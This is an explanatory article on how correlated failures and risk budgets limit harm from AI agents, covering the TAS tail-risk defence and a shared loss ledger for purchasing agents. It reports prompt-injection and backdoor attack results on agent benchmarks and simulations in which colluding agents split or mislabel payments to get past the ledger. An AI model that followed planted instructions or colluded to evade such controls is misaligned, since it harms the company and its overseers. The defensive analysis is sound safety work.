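Whether correlation is good or bad depends on what counts as failure. If a plan fails when any step fails, positive correlation usually helps, because the failures fall on fewer runs. If the steps are safeguards and harm requires all of them to fail, positive correlation makes harm more likely. (How correlation affects the size of a group's total loss is a separate question.)

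Li illustrates both effects with two steps that each fail 5% of the time, using an average correlation measured in a security system:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

The correlation lowers the chance of any failure by about 15% and makes a double failure 6.7 times as likely. Adding the probabilities gives 10%, a safe upper bound on the chance of any failure with or without the correlation. Multiplying them to find the chance that two safeguards both fail gives 0.25%, which is far too low if the safeguards are correlated. Without information about the correlation, the lowest safe bound for a double failure is 5%, the chance that a given safeguard fails.

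### Three steps that fail half the time

For two steps, each step's failure probability and the probability that both fail are enough to calculate the exact probability that at least one fails. For three or more steps, even knowing these probabilities exactly for every step and every pair may not be enough.

Suppose that three steps each fail half the time and that any two of them fail together a quarter of the time. Tossing coins can produce these numbers in several ways. The first step fails if one coin lands heads, the second fails if another coin lands heads, and the third follows one of three rules:

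| The third step fails if | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| a third coin lands heads | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| the first two coins differ | 3/4 | 0 |
| the first two coins match | 1 | 1/4 |

Every pair of steps looks independent under all three rules, but three safeguards with these numbers might never all fail together, or might do so a quarter of the time.

Li gives a formula for the range of failure probabilities that pairwise information allows, which in this example runs from 3/4 to 1. He also constructs two cases in which every pair of steps has the same correlation of 0.08. The chance of at least one failure is 73% in one and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% for independent steps. Positive correlation in every pair therefore doesn't guarantee that a plan is less likely to fail than if its steps were independent. That guarantee requires a stronger condition on all the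 steps together, called *association*.

Pairwise information can still improve the upper bound. Li uses a bound that subtracts from the sum only the overlaps between linked steps, where the links form a chain or tree without loops. If ten failures at 1% each always coincide, there are nine links with an overlap of 1% each, so the bound is 10% − 9% = 1%, which is exact in this case. With three or more steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair can subtract too much. The same ten steps have 45 pairs, which would give 10% − 45% = −35%.

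### Correlations in a security agent

Li measured the correlation between two steps used to detect attacks in network traffic. A language model first classifies the traffic by type of attack and then identifies the variant. At each step, *conformal prediction* produces a set of possible labels, and the step fails if the true label isn't in the set. This method keeps the average failure rate at or below a chosen level, here 5% per step, so the union bound on the chance that at least one step fails is 10%.

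The tests used six open language models on two datasets. The correlation between failures was close to zero for every model on one dataset and ranged from 0.15 to 0.78 on the other. The overall failure rate averaged 7.3%, well below the bound of 10%, but correlation explains less than half of the difference. Steps often failed less than the permitted 5%, so the two steps' failure rates added up to about 8.4% on average. Overlapping failures account for the remaining drop to 7.3%.

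It takes a lot of data to prove that a system's risk is below the union bound. By checking both steps on the same cases, Li obtained an average upper bound of 8.6%, which is 13.7% lower than the union bound. When he instead combined separate bounds for each step with one for both failing together, as an operator might have to do with parts from different suppliers, the improvement was only 0.6%. These results used 3,500 test cases per model on one dataset and 1,376 on the other. With 397 and 109 cases, even checking both steps on the same cases gave a bound of 12.4%, worse than adding the two steps' limits. Rare joint failures are especially hard to detect. If both steps fail together once in 1,000 cases, an operator needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

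An earlier version of the experiment found an average correlation of 0.78, but this was an artefact. The second step's labels were the first step's labels renamed, so a mistake in one was always a mistake in the other. When Li replaced the second step with a separate task, the average fell to 0.30.

He then tested whether the remaining correlation came from using the same model for both steps. On the dataset with correlated failures, the correlation was 0.513 with one model and 0.509 with two different models. When he shuffled the cases so that the two steps no longer looked at the same traffic, the correlation fell to 0.006. The failures probably correlate because some traffic is hard for every model. If this holds for other tasks, having a second model check the first would give less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests. The evidence is limited to one preprint, two datasets,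 fairly small models and chains of at most two steps.

Li also tested what happens when a step's failure limit comes from the wrong setting. He ran first-step classifiers calibrated on one dataset on traffic from the other. The limit for the step was 5%, but in all 12 tests the true label was missing from the set in every one of 2,000 cases. Two of the models still ranked the correct label first in more than three quarters of the cases, but with too little confidence to include it in the set. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the true labels. The limits for the two steps would still have added up to 10% despite these failures.

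## A shared limit on rare, severe losses in an agent's workflow

Dividing a failure budget in advance limits the chance that something goes wrong, but not how much damage follows. It also requires a complete plan, but many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one. Such an agent can instead draw on one shared budget as it works.

### A limit on the average

The standard model of this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action. The constrained version, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a book in 1999, adds a cost c for each action and a limit d on the expected total cost:

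maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

A multiplier λ enforces the limit d. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ × (expected cost − d). The designer chooses d, and training finds λ, usually by raising it while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost is under, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes.

The discussion of penalties and budgets compared three plans: cautious (value 10, risk 1), middling (13, 3) and bold (30, 12). With a risk limit of 4, the multiplier settles at about 1.82, where the cautious and bold plans tie. The best policy randomly picks the bold plan 27% of the time and the cautious plan otherwise. Its average risk is exactly 4 and its average value is 15.5, compared with 13 for the middling plan. Altman showed that the best policy in such problems may have to randomise. But whenever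 the agent picks the bold plan, it takes on three times the permitted risk.

A single plan can also have an acceptable average loss and still risk a disaster. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, warn that a self-driving car that stays in its lane only "on average" could have catastrophic accidents. Suppose 99 runs in a hundred each have a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 300. The average is 3.99, just within a limit of 4. The problem shows up in the expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 5% of runs, which is 60.8, about fifteen times the limit.

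### How the system scores and checks a step

The preprint *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* applies a tail limit to agents built on language models. Its system, TAS, keeps a *safety state* made up of the user's request, everything the agent has observed so far, and the safety cost it has accumulated. The default budget is 20 points for the whole workflow.

TAS first scores a proposed tool call by rules. It puts the call in one of four classes, worth 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, based on keywords in the tool's name and arguments and on signs of personal data or an outside recipient. TAS multiplies these points by a factor for the type of operation, from 0.8 for reading to 2.2 for irreversible actions. It multiplies them again if the call has an outside recipient or contains personal data, and adds as many as 2 points for a risky tool name.

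A language model, GPT-5 mini, then rates the call from 0 to 1, and TAS combines the rating with the rule score into a final cost. The paper gives no formula for combining them, so the following figures are for the rules alone:

| Call | Rule score |
|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Migrate the database | 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 |
| Delete the backups | 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 |
| Send an email to a colleague | at least 12 × 1.8 = 21.6 |

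The email is over budget by itself, because the tool name "send_email" matches two danger keywords. Fifty file reads would also use up the budget. Deleting the backups and then migrating scores 15.8, the same as migrating first and deleting afterwards. Both orders are within budget, so the rules don't account for the interaction between these steps.

The language model could catch a harm that depends on a combination of steps. TAS adds up the steps' risk scores, but each score can depend on the whole safety state, and a sum can represent any interaction between steps if each score measures the harm a step adds given the steps before it. For example, a scorer given the information that the backups were gone could give the migration a much higher risk score.

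The scorer probably wouldn't have this information. The paper says the scorer receives the current workflow context, but the printed prompt has no field for earlier steps. It contains only the tool's name, its arguments, some features extracted from them and, optionally, the rule-based class and the goal of the attack. The optional goal field is also a concern, because a defender wouldn't normally know an attacker's goal, and the paper doesn't say whether the experiments used that field.

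### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The cost of a step can vary with what the agent writes, so TAS needs to summarise a range of possible costs. It uses a *spectral risk measure*, which is a weighted average of outcomes sorted from best to worst:

M = ∫ σ(u) q(u) du

Here q(u) is the loss that is not exceeded with probability u, and σ(u) is the weight on that loss. The weights total 1. Expected shortfall is the special case with equal weights in the tail and none elsewhere. In the earlier example, where the worst fifth of outcomes were losses of 5 and 40, putting three quarters of the weight on the 40 raises the measure from 22.5 to 31.25.

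Carlo Acerbi introduced these measures and showed that they are *coherent* if the weights never fall as outcomes get worse (Shapiro and Li, 2026, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*). For any coherent measure, including expected shortfall, the combined risk is at most the sum of the separate risks.

TAS gives no weight to the best 95% of outcomes and weights the rest by eᵘ. Between u = 0.95 and u = 1, eᵘ rises by only 5%, so the result is at most about 2.5% higher than the ordinary expected shortfall.

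To estimate the measure, TAS draws 200 possible outputs for the proposed step from the agent's own language model, scores each, and takes the weighted average of the eleven worst. These samples can show that an email might include a password, but probably not how often a migration fails. Even if the model reproduced the real odds, the 200 samples would miss an outcome with a 1% chance 13% of the time.

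Scores that are too high also distort the estimate. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough loss can change a coherent spectral measure by any amount. In TAS, one mistaken score of 40 among 200 scores that should be near zero raises the estimate by almost 4 points, nearly a fifth of the budget.

TAS then compares the estimate with what remains of the budget:

- If the estimate is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead.
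- If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the workflow then stops.
- If the estimate is higher, TAS rejects the step and has the agent try another. After a set number of failed attempts, for example three, it returns a fixed safe response and ends the workflow.

### Two steps that each pass

The stated aim of TAS is to keep the tail risk of the whole workflow within the budget, but its check covers only the next step. The paper doesn't prove that passing this check keeps the whole workflow within budget, and in general passing doesn't guarantee that.

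Suppose a step has a 1% chance of losing 90 and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, so it passes with a budget of 20. In 99% of runs it loses nothing, so the budget stays at 20 and a second step with the same odds also passes. Over the two steps, the chance of losing 90 is 1.99% and the expected shortfall is 35.8. Over ten such steps, the chance is 9.6% and the expected shortfall is the full 90.

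The budget fails here because TAS subtracts only the loss a step actually causes, so a risky step that happens to cause no loss leaves the budget unchanged. The self-driving system of Huang and colleagues instead subtracts each step's risk, whether or not anything goes wrong. If TAS did the same, the first step would leave 2 points and the second would fail the check.

For expected shortfall, even that correction works only if a step's risk doesn't depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next step causes a certain loss of 18 or has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 90. Either step has an expected shortfall of 18, which is within the limit. Before the toss, though, the worst 5% of cases consists of 0.5% with a loss of 90 and 4.5% with a loss of 18, so the expected shortfall is 25.2.

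### What the benchmarks measured

The main tests use Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents with direct prompt injections in the user's message, indirect injections in text that tools return, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted beforehand. The figures below are average attack success rates for agents running on Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The alternatives are simple defences, such as paraphrasing the input or repeating the original instructions.

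| Attack | No defence | Best alternative | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

TAS had the lowest attack success rate in all three categories, though about three in ten attacks or more still succeeded. The paper's text reports improvements over no defence of 48% for direct injection and 70% for indirect injection, but the averages in its results give 41% and 39%.

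Two other benchmarks compare TAS with five recent defences for agents. On Agent-SafetyBench, TAS raised GPT-5.2's safety score from 0.625 to 0.908, while the best competitor reached 0.808. On AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. These results are encouraging, but GPT-5.2 is the newest model tested, and stronger models might respond differently to both the attacks and the defence.

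TAS interfered little with useful work. Without an attack, agents on Agent Security Bench completed 63.6% of tasks with TAS and 61.8% without it. On AgentDojo, TAS raised task completion from 56.7% to 63.3% for GPT-4o and lowered it by half a percentage point for GPT-5.2. A smaller budget blocks more attacks but also more legitimate steps. Agents with TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as agents without a defence, mostly because of the sampling, while the simple defences used at most 1.14 times as much.

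The paper also reports a false positive rate of 36.7% for TAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is 100% minus the share of tasks completed. By the same measure, an agent with no defence has a false positive rate of 43.3%, even though it never flags anything. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the scorer mistakes a harmless step for a dangerous one.

In another test, random errors in 10% of the scores hardly changed the success rate of attacks, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel across 200 samples, but a scorer that has no information about the backups being gone will make the same mistake in all 200.

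### Removing one part at a time

The researchers also removed parts of TAS and repeated the attacks. Averaged over the same four models, the results for direct injection were:

| Version | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Full TAS | 45.2% |
| No modelling of how risk carries over between steps | 57.2% |
| No extra weight on the worst outcomes | 62.5% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% |
| Overall average instead of the tail | 78.9% |
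| No budget | 85.5% |

The second row is the most relevant to interactions because it suggests that scoring steps in isolation lets through another 12% of attacks. But some of the other rows are hard to explain. Removing the extra weight on the worst outcomes should lower a step's risk estimate by at most 2.5%, yet it let through another 17% of attacks. It also cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack from 79.5% to 63.8%. Removing the budget should leave an agent with no defence, but attacks on that version succeeded more often than the 76.9% rate for undefended agents. Either the versions differed in other ways or the results vary a lot between runs, so the table is weak evidence about the value of any one part.

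None of these tests shows that TAS limits severe losses. The benchmarks count successful attacks, regardless of how much damage each would do. The paper also plots the tail of the costs under TAS and other defences. TAS has the smallest tail, but the costs are measured with TAS's own scorer, so the plot leaves out any interaction the scorer doesn't detect.

### A plan that looks worse halfway through

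Tail measures have another difficulty, which would remain even if every cost were correct. A plan is *time consistent* if it is the best choice at the start and remains the best at every later stage. Plans that minimise expected loss have this property. Plans that minimise expected shortfall may not, as Gagne and Dayan (2021) show in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* with a small decision tree. Restated as losses from a database migration, it looks like this:

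- With a 90% chance, the migration succeeds and nothing is lost.
- With a 10% chance, it damages some records, and the agent must choose a remedy:
  - an automatic repair, which loses 1 with a 90% chance and 4 with a 10% chance
  - a restoration from backup, which always loses 2

The agent aims to minimise the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Before the migration, the worst 10% are exactly the cases with damaged records. In those cases, the automatic repair loses 1.3 on average and the restoration loses 2, so the agent plans to repair. Once the damage has happened, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes are those where the repair fails, with a loss of 4. The agent now prefers to restore, even though its plan already allowed for everything it has since learned.

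The check in TAS can cause a similar reversal by rejecting a plan that meets the limit for the whole workflow and allowing one that doesn't. With a budget of 3, the repair plan meets the limit because its expected shortfall is 1.3. But when the agent tries to carry out the repair, TAS estimates a tail risk of 4 for that step and rejects it.

Limits on average cost can lead to the same kind of problem. In the randomised policy example, an agent that had drawn the bold plan and then reapplied the limit of 4 would reject it. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy under limits on expected frequencies may violate Bellman's principle, the rule that after any step, the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal. Limits on each individual run don't have this problem.

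### Three ways to keep a plan consistent

The agent can commit to its original view of the risk. At the start of the migration example, it judges plans by their average loss in the worst 10% of cases. If the records are damaged, it is in that 10%, so it should now judge the remedies by their average loss over all remaining outcomes. The repair loses 1.3 on average and the restoration 2, so the agent keeps to its plan to repair the records. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes earlier work that breaks expected shortfall down over time in this way, using a risk level that changes as events unfold. The agent's state has to include the current risk level.

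A *nested* risk measure works backwards from the end of the plan. The agent finds the tail risk of the last step, treats it as a loss when finding the tail risk of the step before, and so on. After the damage, the restoration scores 2 and the repair scores 4, so the agent chooses to restore. Before the migration, it counts the damage as a loss of 2 and already plans to restore.

Nesting can make an agent far too cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their tree to include a still worse outcome, a loss of 7 in the units used here, which follows only if four events happen in a row. Each event has a 10% chance, so the loss has a probability of one in 10,000. At each stage, the unlikely event makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes, so the full loss carries back to the start, and the agent would rather accept a certain loss of 6.

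They also compared the approaches in a simulation where an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 3. It can quit at a loss of 2, and it loses 15 if it slips into a pit. All the agents considered the worst 18% of outcomes. The agent that committed to its original view headed for the goal from everywhere on the grid, even beside the pit. The one that reassessed the risk at every step set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped towards the pit. The one with a nested measure quit at the start.

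A nested score also depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of losing 100, and its score is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. If a single event decides the loss, the score is 10. If the loss requires two successive events, each with a 10% chance, the nested score is 100, although the final losses have the same probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that, under fairly general assumptions, the average and the worst case are the only coherent measures that are time consistent and depend solely on the probabilities of the total.

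A nested score also isn't always an upper bound on the whole plan's tail risk. In the coin-toss example, the nested score is 18, while the expected shortfall before the toss is 25.2.

Time consistency is also a weak test of a plan's quality. Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions, a suitable choice of risk measures for the later stages can make a given policy time consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better.

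The third remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state and require every run to stay within it. In Sootla and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, each cost is subtracted from the budget as it occurs. In theory the penalty becomes infinite once the budget is negative, but in practice they use a large finite number. The agent can learn to act more carefully as the budget runs down. If training starts from randomly chosen budgets, one policy can work for all of them.

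TAS also records the accumulated cost, but uses it only to check the next step, whereas Sootla and colleagues train the agent to plan its whole run around the remaining budget. In the migration example with a budget of 3, such an agent would plan from the start to restore damaged records rather than repair them, because a repair might cost 4, and it would have no reason to change the plan later. The drawback is that the limit has to hold in every run, so the agent can't do anything useful if every useful action has even a tiny chance of a loss larger than the budget.

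## A loss budget for fifty purchasing agents

Even if each agent's losses are capped, a group of agents can together lose too much. Suppose fifty agents buy supplies for one company. Each looks after one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000 in a trading day, and on ordinary days the agents stay within that. Then an alert warns that a supplier's prices are rising, and all fifty buy at once. Every order passes its own check, but together they put far more than $250,000 at risk. The orders in effect form one plan, but no one scored their combined risk because each agent planned its order separately.

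Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulate this company in their preprint *The Irreversibility Budget*. They propose one risk budget for all its agents, enforced by a trusted program that the agents can't alter.

### How the ledger charges a purchase

The budget counts *residual loss*, the money the company cannot recover. If the company orders $20,000 of parts and gets $15,000 back by cancelling, the residual loss is $5,000. In the simulation, the share recovered varies from purchase to purchase and averages 75%, so the average residual loss is 25% of the price.

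The amount the company will recover is unknown in advance, so the program deducts the 95% value-at-risk of each purchase's residual loss from the budget. This is 52% of the price, and one order in twenty loses more. A $20,000 order uses up $10,400 of the budget, although it loses only $5,000 on average.

There is a ledger for each agent, one for the workflow it belongs to and one for the company. Before an order goes out, the program takes these steps:

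1. It works out the charge from the type and price of the order.
2. It adds the charge to the amount already reserved or spent in each of the three ledgers.
3. If any total would exceed its budget, it denies the order.
4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three ledgers and lets the order go ahead.

With $240,000 on the company's ledger, a $20,000 order would bring the total to $250,400, so the program denies it. A $15,000 order would bring the total to $247,800, so the program approves it. The program checks the total and reserves the amount in a single operation, because otherwise two agents placing orders at the same moment could both claim the last of the budget. It confirms the reservation when the order completes and releases it if an agent cancels the order.

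The program, not the agent, assigns the charge for each action. It identifies the action from the tool that makes the request and the form of the request. If it doesn't recognise the action, it applies the highest charge among the types that fit.

### Results when the charges are right

Each simulated day has 1,000 ticks. The price alert lasts 50 ticks and raises each agent's chance of proposing a purchase from 0.05% to 5% per tick. Together, the fifty agents make about 24 proposals in ordinary trading and 125 during the alert.

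Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran 300 such days. With only a price cap and a rate limit on each agent, the company exceeded its limit every time and lost 2.4 times the limit on average. With the shared budget, it never exceeded the limit. (Given 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence.)

The average loss under the budget was only 0.48 of the limit, because a purchase is charged at 0.52 of its price but loses 0.25 of it on average. A full ledger holds about thirty purchases worth about $481,000 in total, which lose about $120,000 on average. With that many purchases, good and bad recoveries largely cancel out, so adding up the 95% charges is very cautious when the losses are independent.

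The problem with separate checks grows with the number of agents. With the limit fixed at $250,000, ten agents stayed within it, two hundred lost 9.7 times the limit, and a thousand lost 48 times the limit. Under the shared budget, the average loss stayed near 0.48 times the limit regardless of the number of agents.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once the observed loss reaches the limit. The loss ended at 1.03 times the limit when losses were reported instantly and at 2.2 times when they were reported fifty ticks late. The agents had already placed the orders by the time their losses were reported, which is why the ledger counts a charge before each order.

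Attackers can't get around the ledger by splitting a large payment into small ones. The charge is proportional to the amount, so ten payments of $5,000 use up as much of the budget as one of $50,000. When colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in small payments, separate checks let all of it through, while the ledger let through $459,000 no matter how small the payments were.

The budget also blocks useful purchases. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those during it, and once it ran out, routine orders had to wait for the next day's budget. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra orders a day brought the share of later orders that went through back to 93% and added $75,000 of approved exposure. The basic ledger takes orders as they arrive, without comparing them, so a trivial purchase can use up budget that an important one needs a moment later.

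### When the charges are wrong

The 0.52 charge is based on the company recovering an average of 75% of the price. An event that makes every agent buy could also make the purchases harder to reverse, for example if the supplier stops accepting cancellations. In one test, the alert cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, which raised the average residual loss during the alert from 0.25 of the price to 0.75, well above the charge. The company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while its ledger still showed a total within budget.

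| Condition | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges set at half the correct level | 32% |
| Alert cuts average recovery to 25% | 59% |
| Same alert, new charges after five ticks | 39% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers labelled refundable | 77% |

The rate for the alert is below 100% because some purchases on the ledger came before it and lost only 0.25 on average. A full ledger exceeds the limit when more than about 54% of its purchases, by value, come from the alert. The budget has room for roughly thirty purchases, and 14% of the alert's 125 proposals is 17 or 18, or nearly 60% of the thirty, so a typical run ends just over the limit.

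Raising the charges once the program detects the change helps only if it happens almost immediately. With a delay of five ticks, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of ten ticks was no better than not reacting. The agents propose about 2.5 purchases per tick during the alert, so they fill the remaining budget in about seven ticks, and raising the charges after that is too late to block those purchases.

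Mohammadi and Bindschaedler attribute these failures to correlated losses, but correlation alone would cause far fewer. Suppose all the purchases in a run recovered the same share of their price, drawn from the ordinary distribution. A full ledger would exceed the limit only if that share fell below 48%, which happens in 5% of runs. The other failures occur because 0.52 is the wrong charge for a purchase made during this alert. The loss from a purchase depends on what has happened before it, just as the harm from a migration depends on whether the backups are gone.

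Mislabelling has a similar effect. Refundable payments are charged less against the loss budget than final ones, so colluding agents that labelled final transfers as refundable moved $1.0 million instead of $459,000. The program is supposed to prevent this by identifying each action itself, but it relies on a registry that somebody has to keep accurate.

Charges that are too low are also harder to notice than charges that are too high. Halving every charge is equivalent to doubling the budget, and the ledger shows no sign of the mistake. Charges at four times the correct level let through only 5% of the proposed spending, which a manager would soon notice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

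### Evidence that agents act together

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether real agents respond to a shared trigger in the same way. In τ-bench, where agents use tools to serve customers, they took 165 tasks with at least three attempts each and treated the attempts at a task as a fleet. Attempts at the same task made the same kinds of outside change, such as a payment or a deletion, far more often than they would have if the changes had nothing to do with the task.

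The AgentDojo evidence is closer to the purchasing example because its agents worked on different tasks. When they met the same planted instruction in a shared resource, an average of 84% made the same outside change. Across the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, the lowest rate was 48%.

These results support the assumption that one event can trigger many agents at once, though they come from benchmarks rather than companies. They don't show that recovery falls at the same time. In the simulation, the budget worked during a rush of purchases as long as recovery stayed normal, so the traces provide little evidence of how often the more damaging case, a rush while recovery is low, would occur.

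### Why values-at-risk don't add up

Even when each charge is right, a sum of values-at-risk can be too low, as in the earlier example of two steps that each lose 10 in different outcomes. This can also happen with independent losses, such as two losses of 100 that each have a probability of 4%. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of 0, because the chance of losing nothing is 96%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the value-at-risk of the two together is 100.

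This didn't come up in the purchasing simulation because nearly every purchase loses something, but it would matter a great deal for rare, total losses. If each action had a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise lost nothing, the ledger would charge $0 for each one and the budget would never run out. After fifty independent actions, there would be a 32% chance that the agents had lost more than $250,000.

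Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that a program minimising value-at-risk could put all the money into one bond rather than split it between two that never default together. Financial firms still often estimate their total value-at-risk by adding up the values-at-risk of their branches. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* shows that this sum can also be too low when losses are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large losses are relatively common.

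Expected shortfall avoids the problem because it counts the losses beyond the threshold. Each of the two losses averages 4 × 100 ÷ 5 = 80 in its worst 5% of cases, so the two averages add up to 160. The combined loss has a 0.16% chance of being 200 and a 7.68% chance of being 100. It averages 103.2 in its worst 5% of cases, which is less than 160.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a short proof that the sum of two losses' expected shortfalls is never lower than their combined expected shortfall, however the losses are related. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, and take the five in which the two losses have the highest total. The average total over those five is the average of the first loss plus the average of the second. Neither average can be higher than that loss's average over its own five worst outcomes, so the combined expected shortfall can't exceed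 the sum of the separate ones.

The choice of risk measure also affects the ranking of plans. In the database example, migrating without backups has a 2% chance of losing 500, which is too rare to affect a 95% value-at-risk. "Delete, then migrate" therefore has a value-at-risk of 0.1 and ranks ahead of "rent, then migrate" at 0.5. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, ranks the plans correctly, with 200.1 for "delete, then migrate" and 0.9 for "rent, then migrate".

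Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this weakness of value-at-risk. They used it because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, and their ledger would also work with expected shortfall. But in their simulation, switching would raise the charge only from 0.52 to about 0.6 of the price. The average loss during the alert is 0.75, so purchases would still be undercharged.

### Charging each step for its worst case

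A more cautious designer could charge each step the most harm it could add after any history that the rules permit. This is its *worst-case step cost*. With H for expected harm, h for a history and a for the step:

w(a) = the highest value of H(h, a) − H(h) over all permitted histories h

The sum of these w values is always an upper bound on the plan's joint harm, because the joint harm is the sum of the harm each step adds after the steps before it, and each step's w is at least as large as the harm that step adds.

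The most the company can lose on a purchase is the full price, assuming the order creates no further liabilities. If the ledger charged that price, the company would stay within its limit however little it recovered. But it could then make only $250,000 of purchases instead of $481,000, and in ordinary conditions it would lose about $62,500 on them, a quarter of what it can tolerate. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler similarly found that, in a test mixing refundable and final payments, a ledger with a separate charge for each type let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on total spending. This fell to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

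In the database example, the worst case for a migration is that the backups are gone, which costs 10.

| Plan | Sum of worst-case costs | Joint harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, then migrate | 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Rent, then migrate | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | 0.52 |
| Migrate, then delete | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 | 0.12 |

Every sum is a valid bound, but the dangerous plan has a lower sum than the rental plan and the same sum as the safest one. A budget below 10.1 rules out all three plans, and a budget of 10.2 allows the dangerous plan but not the rental plan.

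The worst case depends on what the rules permit, so a designer can lower it by forbidding the histories that cause it. Suppose the system refuses to migrate a database without backups. The worst case for a migration then falls to 0.02, and the two remaining plans score 0.52 and 0.12, which equal their joint harms. This one rule helps more here than any adjustment to the steps' harm scores. But the designer still has to know about the combination to write the rule and to work out that a migration could cause a harm of 10.

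### A worst-case budget for privacy

Statisticians use a worst-case budget of this kind to protect the people in a database. Under *differential privacy*, a program adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any one person. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed the method successfully.

Let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A program A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

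Pr(A(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(x′) is in S)

A smaller ε means more privacy. For example, at ε = 0.1, the program can count the people with some illness by adding noise that averages 10 people in size to the true count.

The total privacy loss from several queries is at most the sum of their ε values. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) call this basic composition in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. Suppose an analyst has a total ε budget of 1 and asks ten questions with an ε of 0.1 each. Changing one person's record can change the probability of each answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, whatever the earlier answers were. Over ten answers, these factors multiply to at most e^1, or about 2.72. A set of answers with a 1% chance under one version of the record therefore has at most a 2.72% chance under the other.

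The ε values add because the factors multiply, and each ε is a worst-case loss for its step because its factor holds after every possible history. An analyst can therefore choose each question based on previous answers without breaking the bound. Software agents rarely have such a guarantee. In differential privacy, the designer creates it by choosing how much noise to add, but adding noise to a migration would not limit what it might destroy.

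*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that some programs use up the whole sum, so it can't be lowered in general. But a designer who accepts a small chance that the guarantee fails can lower it a great deal. A thousand questions at ε = 0.01 add up to 10, which lets the probability of an outcome differ by a factor of about 22,000 and gives almost no protection. For the same questions, a result called advanced composition gives a total of about 1.76, with an extra failure probability of one in a million. This total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, because the answers are very unlikely to all be revealing in the same direction.

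Rogers and colleagues also studied analysts who choose the ε of each question after seeing earlier answers. The plain sum is still valid then, but plugging the chosen values into the advanced formula is not. They designed a *privacy filter*, a rule that stops the analysis before it exceeds the budget, though its bound is somewhat looser than the advanced formula's. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues later built a filter that matches the advanced formula, in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022). Like the purchasing ledger, it counts the next question before that question is answered.

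A privacy budget limits harm but doesn't show which set of questions is more harmful, because a set with a total privacy loss of 1 may reveal less than another with a total of 0.5.

### Points for irreversible actions

The name "irreversibility budget" comes from *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), an earlier proposal for military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as transmitting permission to fire a weapon). The agent adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, it must pause until a human authorises it to continue.

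Sahoo adds a collective budget for groups of agents, for the same reason that the purchasing company needs one. In his worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5.0 each and a collective budget of 25.0. If each drone used 4.0, it would stay within its own budget, but the total of 32 would exceed the collective budget. The numbers are invented, so the scenario doesn't test whether the budget prevents harm.

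The pause comes later than a denial would in the purchasing ledger. A drone at 4.9 may still make a call that scores 1, which takes it to 5.9 before it has to stop. Sahoo partly makes up for this by requiring agents to show the operator their planned calls and the projected total, so a human can step in earlier.

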